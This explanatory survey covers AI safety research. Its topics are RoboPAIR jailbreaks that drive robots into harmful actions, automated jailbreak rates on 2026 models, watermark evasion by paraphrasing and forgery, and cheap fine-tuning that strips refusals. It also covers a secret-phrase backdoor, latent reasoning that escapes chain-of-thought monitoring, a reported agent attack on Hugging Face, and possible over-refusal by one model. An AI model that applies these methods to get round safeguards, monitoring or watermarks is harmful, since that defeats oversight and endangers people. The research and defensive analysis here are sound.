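Some robots now use a language model to turn spoken or written requests into actions. In *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots*, Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2024) tested three systems. Dolphins, a self-driving model from Nvidia, writes driving plans for short video clips. The researchers used GPT-4o as the planner for Jackal, a wheeled robot. The Unitree Go2, a commercial robot dog, took voice commands through GPT-3.5.

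PAIR often failed on robots because its prompts drew out information instead of actions, or commands the robot did not have. The researchers therefore wrote RoboPAIR, a version that gives the attacker model a list of the robot's functions and adds another model to check that the robot could run the resulting code. They chose seven harmful actions for each system, such as driving into pedestrians or blocking an emergency exit, and tried each one five times.

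| System | Attacker's access | Direct request | PAIR | RoboPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | Full | 5 of 35 | 9 of 35 | 35 of 35 |
| Jackal | Partial | 1 of 35 | 5 of 35 | 35 of 35 |
| Go2 | Voice commands only | 3 of 35 | 17 of 35 | 35 of 35 |

Two human experts checked the results. An attack on Dolphins counted as a success if it only produced a written plan, but the robot dog had to carry out the action.

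*Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), a survey, lists the computation and access that such attacks need as limitations. The Go2 result weakens the point about access. Computation also matters less, because two fixed rewordings that needed no search succeeded in 30 to 35 of 35 attempts on every system. Robey and colleagues concluded that these robots were hardly aligned at all, even for people who weren't trying to attack them. A chatbot can recognise a request for dangerous instructions from its words, but a command to walk forward is harmful only if someone is in the way. The team told the three manufacturers before publishing. The models in these robots are now old, so the figures describe products of 2024.

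### Automated testing in 2026

PAIR and its descendants are still standard tools. Franco (2026) used them on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, a study from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence. It first appeared in June 2026, and Franco later added Fable 5.1. The study covers 7,826 harmful requests, and the attackers were open-weight models with their refusals removed.

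Franco compared PAIR with three other kinds of attack. The first, a tree search called TAP, extends PAIR by developing several prompts at once and dropping the weak ones. The second, a persuasion attack, rewords the request once without seeing any answer. The third applies fixed disguises, such as encoding the text. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, classified the answer as harmful.

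| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR (only some of the requests) | 7.66% | 4.70% | – |
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Single persuasive rewording | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | – |

Fixed disguises have almost stopped working, while attacks that adapt to the model's answers still succeed on a small share of requests. A single rewording succeeded against Fable 5.1, the newest model, about 18 times as often as against Fable 5. These rates cannot be compared with PAIR's 0 per cent on Claude 2 in 2023, because the attackers, requests and judges have all changed.

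The results still depend on how the answers are judged. A single model scored the answers during each attack, and the panel confirmed only 15.5 per cent of the PAIR successes that model had flagged on Opus 4.8. Franco's figures imply that this scorer alone would have put PAIR's success rate at about 49 per cent instead of 7.66. The panel's voting rule also affects the ranking. For tree search and persuasion combined, the attack success rate under the four-judge rule was 5.76 per cent on Opus 4.8 and 8.19 per cent on Fable 5.1. If one judge's vote were enough, the rates would be 10.39 and 9.91 per cent, putting Opus 4.8 slightly behind. Fable 5 was the most robust under every rule.

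Fable 5 also returned no text for 44 per cent of these attempts, compared with 9 per cent for Opus 4.8. Among the attempts that got an answer, tree search succeeded about equally often on the two models (9.7 and 10.1 per cent). Franco therefore attributes most of Fable 5's advantage against tree search to its readiness to refuse. The advantage is real, because refusing is the right response to a harmful request, but Fable 5 could also be refusing ordinary users' harmless requests. All 7,826 requests were harmful, so testing whether it refuses too much would require harmless counterparts like those in JailbreakBench.

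The rates are probably too low, because the panel saw only answers that the first scorer had flagged. Franco did not have people check the verdicts on a large scale. The tests left out the extra filters that companies put around their products, and those filters would lower the rates. The comparison between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 is the least certain, because Franco used a newer attacker model on Fable 5.1 and has not repeated the Fable 5 tests with it.

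## Watermarks for machine-written text: the University of Maryland

Several groups at the University of Maryland have studied whether it is possible to tell that a model wrote a text. Teachers want to know this about essays, and social media companies want to find automated accounts. AI developers also care because machine-written text is often worse training material than human writing.

A detector can look for habits typical of machine writing, or the developer can build a hidden pattern, called a watermark, into everything the model writes. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) proposed the best-known design. Tom Goldstein, a co-author, had also worked on Maryland's certified defence against patches.

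### The green list

Before a language model writes a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and then converts the scores into probabilities. The watermark changes the scores just before that conversion:

1. A hash function turns the previous token into a number that looks random but is always the same for that token.
2. This number seeds a random split of the vocabulary into a green list, which holds a share γ of all tokens, and a red list, which holds the rest.
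3. The program adds a small constant δ to the score of every green token.
4. The model picks a token from the adjusted probabilities, and the process starts again with that token.

Adding δ multiplies a green token's odds against a red one by e^δ, which is about 7.4 when δ is 2. If the model is equally likely to write "grey" or "overcast" and only "grey" is green, the chance of "grey" rises from 50 to 88 per cent. The lists change after a different word, and "overcast" may then be green, so a reader notices nothing odd.

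Anyone who knows the hash function can rebuild the lists from the text alone and count the green tokens, without access to the model. A person who knows nothing about the lists will use green tokens at a rate of about γ. If a text has T tokens and G of them are green, the detector calculates

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

In a text of 200 tokens with γ = 0.25, chance would produce about 50 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 6.1. If the detector counts 90, z is (90 − 50)/6.1, or about 6.5. Kirchenbauer and colleagues flagged a text when z was above 4, which happens by chance about three times in 100,000. A 200-token text needs at least 75 green tokens to be flagged.

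The Maryland researchers tested the watermark on about 500 passages of 200 tokens from OPT-1.3B, a small open-weight model, with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2. The passages contained an average of 159.5 green tokens, compared with the 100 expected by chance, and the detector caught 98.4 per cent of them.

The false alarm rate holds only if the tokens are independent, and repetition breaks that assumption. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", a person who writes the name thirty times produces thirty green tokens. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore recommended counting a repeated phrase only once.

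### Text that leaves no choice

Almost everyone who starts a sentence with "The quick brown fox" finishes it the same way, and many lines of computer code are just as predictable. Researchers call such text low-entropy. A person and a model produce the same words, so no detector can tell which of them wrote the text, and a watermark has no word choices to influence.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues' first version banned red tokens completely, which would sometimes have stopped a model from writing "Obama" after "Barack". The version with δ avoids this. If the model gives "Obama" a probability of 99.9 per cent and the word is red, a δ of 2 lowers the probability to 99.3 per cent at worst. The model still almost always writes the name, but the name adds no evidence that the text is watermarked. Most of the passages the detector missed were similarly predictable, and many were text that the model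 had memorised. When the researchers left out the quarter of passages with the lowest entropy, the detector identified all the rest.

A larger δ produces more green tokens, so detection needs less text, but it also pushes the model more often towards words it would not otherwise have chosen. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* describes the effect on quality as negligible, but *Necessary and Sufficient Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) reports that even the softer version lowers text quality.

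Other designs try to avoid this trade-off. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) calls the green list a biased watermark because it changes the model's probabilities, and contrasts it with unbiased watermarks, which leave them unchanged. Suppose a model gives "overcast" a probability of 55 per cent. Ordinary software draws a random number between 0 and 1 and writes "overcast" if the number is below 0.55. An unbiased watermark can instead calculate that number from a secret key and the preceding words. "Overcast" still appears 55 per cent of the time on average, but someone with the key can check whether the words match the numbers.

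### The dispute over detection

Two months after the green-list paper, another Maryland team questioned whether detection could work at all. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) proved a limit on how well any detector can perform in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* Aounon Kumar and his co-author Soheil Feizi also worked on erase-and-check.

The limit concerns the AUROC, a common measure of a detector's quality. It is the chance that the detector gives a random machine text a higher score than a random human text. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1 and a guess has 0.5. Sadasivan and colleagues showed that

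AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

TV is the total variation distance between human and machine text. A person and a model each have some probability of writing a text in a given set, and TV is the largest gap between those two probabilities over all possible sets. It is 0 if both are equally likely to write any given text, and 1 if no text could come from both.

The proof follows from this definition, because the texts a detector flags are one such collection. The share of machine texts it flags can therefore exceed the share of human texts it flags by at most TV. If TV is 0.2 and a university accepts one false accusation for every 100 human essays, the detector can catch at most 21 per cent of the machine-written ones. Out of 1,000 essays, 100 of them machine-written, it would correctly flag at most 21 and wrongly accuse nine students. Averaging the same limit over all false alarm rates gives the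 bound on the AUROC, which is 0.68 when TV is 0.2.

The theorem does not show that TV is small, and nobody can measure TV directly for real writing because there are far too many possible texts. Sadasivan and colleagues offered estimates suggesting that more advanced models come closer to human writing, and argued that someone could also train a model to imitate a particular person. A watermark deliberately increases TV. People almost never write 90 green tokens in 200 by accident, so the bound does not prevent detection of a fresh watermark.

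A month later, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues in the same department replied with *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023). They accepted the bound but considered it too pessimistic, because it applies to detection from a single text. Someone who suspects that a social media account is automated can collect hundreds of posts. If n independent texts come from the same source, the distance between a human collection and a machine collection approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows. The number of texts needed is proportional to 1/TV², where TV is the distance for single texts, so halving that distance quadruples the number needed.

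Suppose 60 per cent of a model's posts have a certain feature, 40 per cent of people's posts have it, and there is no other difference. TV is then 0.2, and an investigator can learn little from one post. But in 100 posts, a bot would have about 60 with the feature and a person about 40. An investigator who classified any account with more than 50 such posts as a bot would be wrong only two or three per cent of the time.

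Chakraborty and colleagues' result assumes that all the texts come from one source, an assumption that fails if a person writes some posts and a model writes the others. The simplest version also assumes that the texts are independent, although the researchers derived another version for texts that depend on each other. The calculation describes the best possible detector, which would use the exact probabilities of a person and of the model writing any given text. Real detectors don't have these probabilities. The researchers tested real detectors on four datasets and reported that longer texts and larger samples improved detection.

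The two results are compatible and rest on the same piece of statistics. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey, identifies the length and number of the texts as the main point in dispute. Which result matters more depends on the case. A platform looking for bots can wait for more posts, but a teacher usually has to judge a single essay.

### Paraphrasing

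Sadasivan and colleagues also tested four kinds of detector on disguised machine text. They had a second language model reword passages of about 300 tokens, then reword its own output, for up to five rounds in all. One detector checks for the green-list watermark, and another is a network that OpenAI trained to recognise machine text. DetectGPT tests how probable the text is according to a language model. The last kind searches a database of everything the model has written for a close match.

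| Detector | Measure | Before paraphrasing | After paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green-list watermark | Machine texts caught, with 1% false alarms | 99.3% | 9.7% |
| OpenAI's trained detector | Machine texts caught, with 1% false alarms | 100% | 60% |
| DetectGPT | AUROC | 96.5% | 25.2% |
| Database search | Accuracy | 100% | below 60% |

An AUROC of 25.2 per cent is much worse than guessing. In about three pairs out of four, DetectGPT rated the paraphrased machine text as more human than the real human text.

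Human raters gave 89 per cent of the reworded passages high marks for grammar and quality, but only 77 per cent high marks for keeping the original content. The lost content could matter to a student, though perhaps not to a spammer. The paraphrasers were models from 2023, and current ones would probably lose less.

Some of the watermark remained. Otherwise the detector would have caught only 1 per cent of the texts, its false alarm rate. Chakraborty and colleagues' argument therefore applies here too. Suppose paraphrasing leaves 30 per cent of tokens green, where chance would give 25 per cent. The z-score is then 1.6 for 200 tokens and 4 for 1,200 tokens.

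Detectors that don't use a watermark also have trouble with text that nobody has paraphrased, though many of their makers claim an accuracy of 99 per cent or more. *RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark led from the University of Pennsylvania, tested twelve detectors, four of them closed products. Its test set has more than 6 million machine-written texts from 11 models in 8 subject areas, and includes 11 ways of disguising the text. The disguises easily fooled the detectors, and so did ordinary changes, such as a different method of picking tokens, a setting that discourages repetition, or a model the detector had not seen before. A watermark avoids the last problem because its detector looks for a known key rather than a model's style.

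### Forging a watermark

A high z means that a text is very unlikely to contain so many green tokens by accident, but someone could have put them there deliberately. Sadasivan and colleagues showed that an attacker could learn a watermark's pattern by sending the model many queries, then write an offensive text that the detector would attribute to the model, and the company that runs the model would be blamed.

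Jovanović and colleagues at ETH Zurich automated this kind of attack in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (2024). They estimated a one-time cost of less than $50 per watermark at ChatGPT's prices, and forged a strengthened version of the green-list watermark more than 80 per cent of the time. They also found that an attacker who has learned the pattern can both forge and remove the watermark, although many researchers had believed that watermarks that were easier to forge would be harder to remove. *Beyond A Fixed Seal* (2026) continues this work with an attack that learns from 10,000 watermarked texts, fewer than earlier attacks required. Its experiments used small open-weight models, so the result may not carry over to the watermarks in commercial products.

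Forgery also makes it harder to decide who should be able to run the detector. A public detector lets any teacher check an essay, but it also gives forgers the watermark's pattern, or at least a way to test their forgeries. Kirchenbauer and colleagues had described both a public detector and one that the developer keeps private.

### Watermarks in commercial models

Google has watermarked Gemini's text with its own method, SynthID-Text, since 2024, according to Every's *Claude's Text Watermark, Explained* (2026). SynthID-Text draws several candidate tokens using the model's own probabilities, then runs a kind of knockout tournament in which scores calculated from a secret key and the preceding tokens decide the winner. Anthropic uses a version of it for Claude. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) traces this family of methods to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist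 Scott Aaronson, while Every points to the Maryland paper as an earlier, similar method. Like the green list, SynthID-Text uses recent words and a secret to determine which tokens to favour.

Anthropic began watermarking with the models it launched after 2 August 2026. By early December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models, including several older ones. Text from six of the older models may not reliably carry the watermark if a user changes the settings that control how the model picks tokens.

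Anthropic says the watermark has no practical effect on quality. It cites its own tests and a Google DeepMind experiment in which some Gemini users received watermarked answers. Their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings did not differ significantly from those for answers without the watermark. Both companies have an interest in this result, and outsiders cannot easily check it because they don't have the same model without its watermark.

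The limits that Kirchenbauer and colleagues described in 2023 still apply. Anthropic acknowledges that detection works poorly on short passages, that facts and code leave little room for a watermark, and that a complete rewrite removes it. A positive result also does not prove that Claude is the author, because an article that a person wrote and Claude translated carries the mark too.

Anthropic's detector is in a private preview, open only to regulators, journalists, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and similar groups. Because each company has its own key, the detector cannot show whether another company's model wrote a text.

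*Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) examines whether someone without the key could confirm that Claude has a watermark. Desyatirikov adapted a published test in which a model writes a number and then chooses one of four fruits. If the watermark uses a fixed key, the number's last digits should consistently push the choice towards particular fruits. The test detected a watermark that he had added to an open model, but found none in ten different set-ups on Claude Fable 5.1.

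One possible reason is that SynthID-Text does not mark a choice when the same preceding words have already occurred, and a developer could count words in the prompt as well. A test that asks the model to copy a number from the prompt would then measure only unmarked choices. Desyatirikov demonstrated this on the open model but could not tell whether Claude works this way.

His redesigned test made the model assemble a new 40-digit number. On Fable, the probability of the preferred fruit varied by 0.57 depending on the last digit, compared with 0.07 and 0.12 on two other Claude models that had no watermark at the time. The result was still inconclusive under the rules he had set in advance, because Fable refused 44 per cent of the requests, and more often for some digits than others. An open model without a watermark also showed a variation of 0.59. The strongest evidence came later, when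 Anthropic added watermarks to the two comparison models and one of them developed a shift of the same size, with no refusals. That favours the watermark as the explanation, but for now the public mostly has to rely on a company's word that its text is watermarked.

### Marking laws

Companies are adding watermarks now largely because of the EU AI Act. Article 50(2) requires providers of AI systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable form. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply. It also postponed the rules for high-risk systems by much longer, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains. Breaches of Article 50 can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide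 turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL's *AI Act update enforcement begins as the Digital Omnibus reshapes the timeline*.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* sets out how companies can meet the duty. It asks for marks that are effective, robust and reliable "as far as technically feasible", which allows for the weaknesses that the Maryland groups found. Signing is voluntary, but it gives companies a simpler way to show that they comply. Anthropic counted about 190 signatories, and The Indian Express' *Will Anthropic's new AI text watermarking method make Claude's responses worse?* lists OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft among them.

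California's AI Transparency Act, which the state passed in 2024 and later postponed to 2 August 2026, is narrower. It requires large providers to put hidden marks in images, video and audio and to offer a free detection tool, but it does not cover text.

Sadasivan and colleagues warned in 2023 that watermarks would prevent misuse only if every major model had one, because people could otherwise switch to one that didn't. The European rules cover many more companies than any voluntary scheme did, but they are harder to apply to open-weight models, since anyone who runs a model on their own computer controls how it picks tokens and can leave the watermark out.

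### Recurrent depth

Three of the six researchers behind the green-list watermark, Geiping, Kirchenbauer and Goldstein, later worked with colleagues on a new design for language models, described in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025). A standard model passes its activations through each of its layers once before it writes a token. A recurrent-depth model can send them through the same group of layers many times, so it can spend more computation on a hard problem without writing more text. The team trained one such model as a proof of concept. The extra computation greatly improved its results on reasoning tasks, and the team considered it an advantage that the model did not have to put its reasoning into words.

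Many safety researchers see this as a danger. Most current models work through a problem in written steps, called a chain of thought, which people can read to check for bad behaviour. On 2 September 2026, Rediff described reports suggesting that GPT-6 Astra uses recurrent depth. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, called this "the single worst development for AI security and safety to date". He had helped investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face in July, and said the investigation had relied heavily on reading the agents' chains of thought. He asked OpenAI to publish more about Astra's design and to let outsiders assess it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if the reports were true, OpenAI seemed to be breaking one of the industry's few red lines.

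Rediff did not mention the Maryland paper. Even if Astra uses recurrent depth, that would not show that OpenAI took the idea from Goldstein's group or built the model in the same way.

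## Fine-tuning risks and accountability: Princeton

Most of the attacks on language models described so far change only what a model reads, but many customers can also change the model itself. A company that wants its own chatbot can download an open-weight model and fine-tune it, or pay a developer such as OpenAI to fine-tune a closed model on examples it uploads. At Princeton, Xiangyu Qi, Prateek Mittal, Peter Henderson and their colleagues studied how fine-tuning affects a model's refusals. Arvind Narayanan, who first became known for tracing supposedly anonymous data back to individuals, and his doctoral student Sayash Kapoor asked more broadly whose job it is to make AI safe and how outsiders can check.

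### Ten examples for less than 20 cents

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's paid service and the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama-2-Chat on their own computers. They tested the models on 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 uses that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful), and the harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5.

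The researchers first trained the models on harmful requests paired with harmful answers, none of which appeared in the test. Ten such pairs raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's average score from 1.13 to 4.75, and OpenAI charged less than $0.20 for the training. Llama-2-Chat's score rose from 1.06 to 3.58 after only five updates to its parameters.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, harmfulness rate before and after | Llama-2-Chat, harmfulness rate before and after |
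|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 examples teaching obedience | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca (ordinary instructions) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (ordinary instructions) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own standing instructions to the model.

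The examples in the third row contained nothing harmful, and neither OpenAI's moderation tool nor GPT-4 flagged any of them. They trained the model to adopt the identity of an assistant that always obeys. The last two rows cover Alpaca and Dolly, which are standard collections of everyday questions and answers. Fine-tuning on either for a single pass made both models less safe, so people with no bad intentions can also be affected. A school that fine-tuned a chatbot for its pupils could lose some of the refusals it relied on without noticing.

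When Qi and colleagues added 100 examples of proper refusals to the 100 harmful examples in the training data, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate fell from 91.8 to 23.0 per cent, still far above its rate before fine-tuning. Testing a model after fine-tuning can also miss harmful behaviour. The researchers trained one model to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a secret phrase. It gave the most harmful kind of answer to 4.2 per cent of plain requests, but to 63.3 per cent of those with the phrase, which an auditor would not know to try.

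A University of Illinois team that included Daniel Kang soon reported a similar result for GPT-4, a much stronger model. *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning* (2023) reports that fine-tuning on 340 examples, written with the help of a weaker model, removed GPT-4's refusals with a success rate of up to 95 per cent. The model still did nearly as well as before on standard tests of usefulness. In *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* (2023), researchers found that OpenAI's filter rejected their harmful datasets for GPT-4 but accepted their harmless ones, which raised the model's average harmfulness score from 1.07 to 4.6 out of 5.

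### Shallow safety alignment

It is odd that these attacks can undo safety training with ten examples, since the training itself uses far more. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) proposed an explanation in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, which won an outstanding paper award in 2025 at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. They argued that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a model's answer, which they call shallow safety alignment.

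Llama-2-Chat began its answers to the 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1 per cent of the time. The researchers then took the pretrained Llama 2, which has had no safety training, and made it begin its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". Its harmfulness rate fell from 68.6 to 2.1 per cent. People rarely refuse a request in writing and then fulfil it, so the model had already learned from ordinary text to continue a refusal as a refusal. Safety training can therefore make a model refuse harmful requests by teaching it little more than how to begin its answers.

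To see whether real models had taken this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared each safety-trained model with its pretrained version using the KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. They fed both versions the same request x and the same harmful answer, one token at a time, and calculated at each position k

D(k) = Σ p_safe(v) · log( p_safe(v) / p_base(v) )

Here p_safe(v) and p_base(v) are the probabilities that the two versions assign to v as the next token, after the request and the first k − 1 tokens of the harmful answer. The sum covers every token in the vocabulary. D(k) is zero if the two versions assign the same probability to every token.

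Suppose there are only two possible next tokens, one that begins a refusal and one that begins a harmful answer. The pretrained model gives the refusal a probability of 20 per cent, and the safety-trained model gives it 99 per cent. The divergence, D, is then about 1.5. Further into the answer, the pretrained model might give a token 50 per cent and the safety-trained model 55 per cent, which makes D 0.005. For both Llama 2 and Google's Gemma, the researchers found a large divergence over the first few tokens and a much smaller one over later tokens, so once a harmful answer is under way, the safety-trained model continues it much as the pretrained model would.

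Neither stage of safety training does much to teach the model anything beyond opening with a refusal. People who write example answers do not write half of a harmful reply and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on its own answers, and once it has learned to open with a refusal, it hardly ever produces a harmful opening that could receive a low score.

This account gives several attacks a common explanation. An attacker who can write the start of the model's answer skips the refusal. Given five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-Chat continued it 42.1 per cent of the time. For the same reason, GCG, the suffix search from Carnegie Mellon, tries to make the model start its answer by agreeing. Fine-tuning on harmful examples changes the model's predictions most on the first few tokens, because those predictions are furthest from the training data. In one run, six updates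 raised the attack success rate from 1.5 to 87.9 per cent.

### Two ways to make it deeper

The divergence measurements alone do not prove that shallowness causes these failures. Qi and colleagues tested that by changing the depth. They fine-tuned Llama-2-Chat on 256 examples, many of which began with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer and then broke off into a refusal. They mixed in ordinary requests with the model's own original answers so that it would stay useful. The divergence on later tokens rose, and the model became harder to attack:

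| Attack on Llama-2-Chat | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG suffixes (AdvBench requests) | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Many random samples with varied settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

Its win rate in a test of general helpfulness fell from 51.8 to 49.5 per cent. Harmful fine-tuning could still undo its safety training, though often less thoroughly than before.

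The second remedy is for companies that fine-tune models on behalf of customers. Ordinary fine-tuning pushes the model towards every token in the customer's data. Qi and colleagues multiplied each push by a weight

w = 2σ( β · (log p_original − log p_new) )

where p_original and p_new are the probabilities that the model gave the token before fine-tuning and gives it now, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. At the start the two probabilities are equal and w is 1. As the token becomes more likely, w falls, and β controls how quickly. They set β to 2 for the second to fifth tokens, 0.5 for the first, and 0.1 for the rest. By the time an early token with a β of 2 has become ten times as likely, its weight is down to 0.02, while a later token's would still be 0.89. The customer can therefore change most of an answer but not much of its opening.

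With this rule, fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples produced an attack success rate of 4.6 per cent on Llama-2-Chat, compared with 88.9 per cent for ordinary fine-tuning. On Gemma the figures were 1.9 and 81.6 per cent. Fine-tuning for legitimate purposes lost little on a task of summarising conversations, where Llama scored 50.1 instead of 51.7, but its accuracy on school mathematics was 37.4 per cent instead of 41.7. The rule does not protect open-weight models, because anyone who has the parameters can fine-tune them without it.

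Later research has also examined how far into an answer safety training takes effect. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's activations still contain a clear signal that an answer is harmful when the answer is well under way. The signal is concentrated in the special tokens that normally mark the start of the model's turn, so a developer can detect it by inserting those tokens partway through the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how much training reduces the likelihood of harmful tokens at each position. On tokens 20 to 100, its training method suppressed harmful tokens about 2.7 times as much as a standard method, and the model was better at resisting attacks that supply the opening of a harmful answer.

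### Safeguards that survive fine-tuning

A company that releases an open-weight model can no longer filter requests, close accounts or check the data used for fine-tuning, so any protection has to be in the parameters and survive attempts to train it out. In 2024 two teams claimed to have built such protection. *Representation Noising*, or RepNoise, trains a model so that its activations on harmful material look like random noise. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* introduced TAR, which scrambles the activations for dangerous knowledge and then trains the model against simulated fine-tuning attacks. The TAR team claimed that it withstood up to 5,000 training steps in tests with 28 "adversaries".

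Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), including Carlini and Nasr, re-tested both safeguards in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They mostly used attacks that the original teams had claimed their safeguards could resist.

Repeating the attacks was enough to break the defences. The original RepNoise test presented the training data in the same order every time. When Qi and colleagues shuffled the data and ran the attack five times, at two of the three learning rates the worst run left the model about as harmful as one with no defence. The RepNoise team had noted in an appendix that the method was very sensitive to the random seed, the number that determines the shuffling.

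The Princeton group tested TAR with multiple-choice questions on knowledge relevant to biological weapons. TAR had reduced the model's accuracy to about 25 per cent, the level of guessing. The TAR team had reported that three attacks failed or only partly worked, but the Princeton group found that each raised accuracy above 60 per cent in the best of five runs, close to the original model's level. The researchers also found that the defence worked by making the first few updates very unstable, which ruined the model. A common training schedule that starts with smaller updates avoided this.

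The TAR model also still contained the knowledge. Training it on harmless biology text that included none of the answers largely restored its accuracy on weapons questions. With an earlier version, putting the question in the model's usual chat format was enough to raise accuracy above 45 per cent. The newer version fixed this but responded badly to harmless biology questions.

Qi and colleagues also objected to how the TAR team had summarised its results. Of the 28 adversaries, 20 were the same attack on the same data with different settings, and the main table reported an average. A defence that stops 27 of 28 attacks has an excellent average, but an attacker needs only the one that works. The researchers suggested safe ratings as a better model for such claims. A TL-15 rating means only that the safe withstood an expert using a specified set of common tools for 15 minutes.

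The TAR team accepted part of the criticism and thanked five of the Princeton paper's authors for discussions. It corrected contaminated data and reported that results varied between runs at 1,000 steps but were stable at 500. In the abstract of their ICLR paper, Tamirisa and colleagues (2025) claim resistance to "hundreds of steps" of fine-tuning.

Independent tests in 2026 found that this kind of defence gives little protection. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) attacked 21 open-weight models in nine ways, trying 40 combinations of settings for each attack on each model. They counted only attacks that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge and reasoning test by no more than a tenth, since a badly damaged model is of little use to a criminal. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, every model reached at least 0.74 under its worst attack. One of them, a version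 of Llama-3 with circuit breakers, the Carnegie Mellon defence, held up no better than the rest. TAR lowered worst-case harmfulness by 0.12, but even before any attack the model it protected scored 0.18 on the general test, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. Two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, were as easy to corrupt as the small ones.

In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) at Carnegie Mellon pointed out that pretrained models already contain a great deal of harmful knowledge, so an attacker may need only a jailbreak, without any fine-tuning. Well-known attacks raised success rates on protected models from below 10 per cent to between 16 and 96 per cent.

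*Deep Ignorance* (2025) proposes another approach, which *TamperBench* did not test: filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining data. This looks more promising than hiding knowledge the model already has, but it can't remove dangerous information that a user supplies in the prompt. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no public sign that leading open-weight developers thoroughly test what their models can do once someone has removed the safeguards. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), including Henderson and Zico Kolter, treat such testing as one of the field's unsolved problems in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*.

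### Why safety may not be a property of the model

If nobody can build lasting refusals into a model's parameters, perhaps the parameters are the wrong place to look for safety. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued this in March 2024 in the essay *AI safety is not a model property*. Its starting point is that the same output can be harmless or harmful depending on its use. For example, the text of a phishing email may only ask the reader to open an attached file before a deadline, as thousands of honest emails do, because the malicious part is in the attachment.

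The next premise is that the model does not see the attachment. The person asking for the email decides how much to reveal, and a criminal will reveal nothing suspicious. A model therefore can't reliably tell a criminal's request from an honest one, however well its developer trains it. It can refuse to write any email of that kind, which would make it useless to honest people, or it can write them all. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that, with a few exceptions, defences against misuse have to sit mainly where the context is visible, such as in email filters and in browsers that block dangerous sites. They also thought that much effort was misdirected, including attempts to perfect refusals and laws that apply once a model's training has used a certain amount of computation.

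The main objection concerns dangerous capabilities. The phishing example works because email filters already exist and one successful email does limited damage. If a model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, the request would be harmful in nearly any setting, and no similar filter would protect the victims. The last premise, that outside defences can prevent the harm, is therefore weak in this case. A developer that finds such an ability has to decide whether to release the model, which is a decision about the model itself.

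Narayanan and Kapoor usually respond to such claims by asking about marginal risk, meaning how much the model adds to what a determined person could already find or do. That is the right question, but the answer can change as models improve. The results on tampering support both sides. They confirm that refusals in a downloadable model don't protect anyone from a competent attacker, as the essay would predict. They also make the decision to release a highly capable model's parameters more serious, since nothing added to them can be counted on to last. The argument is a strong reason not to rely on refusals, but a much weaker reason not to measure what a model can do.

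### A safe harbour for outside testers

Measuring these risks from outside a company is legally awkward. Most developers' terms of use forbid attempts to get harmful output, which safety testers have to make. A researcher who reports a jailbreak may lose their account or, in principle, face a lawsuit.

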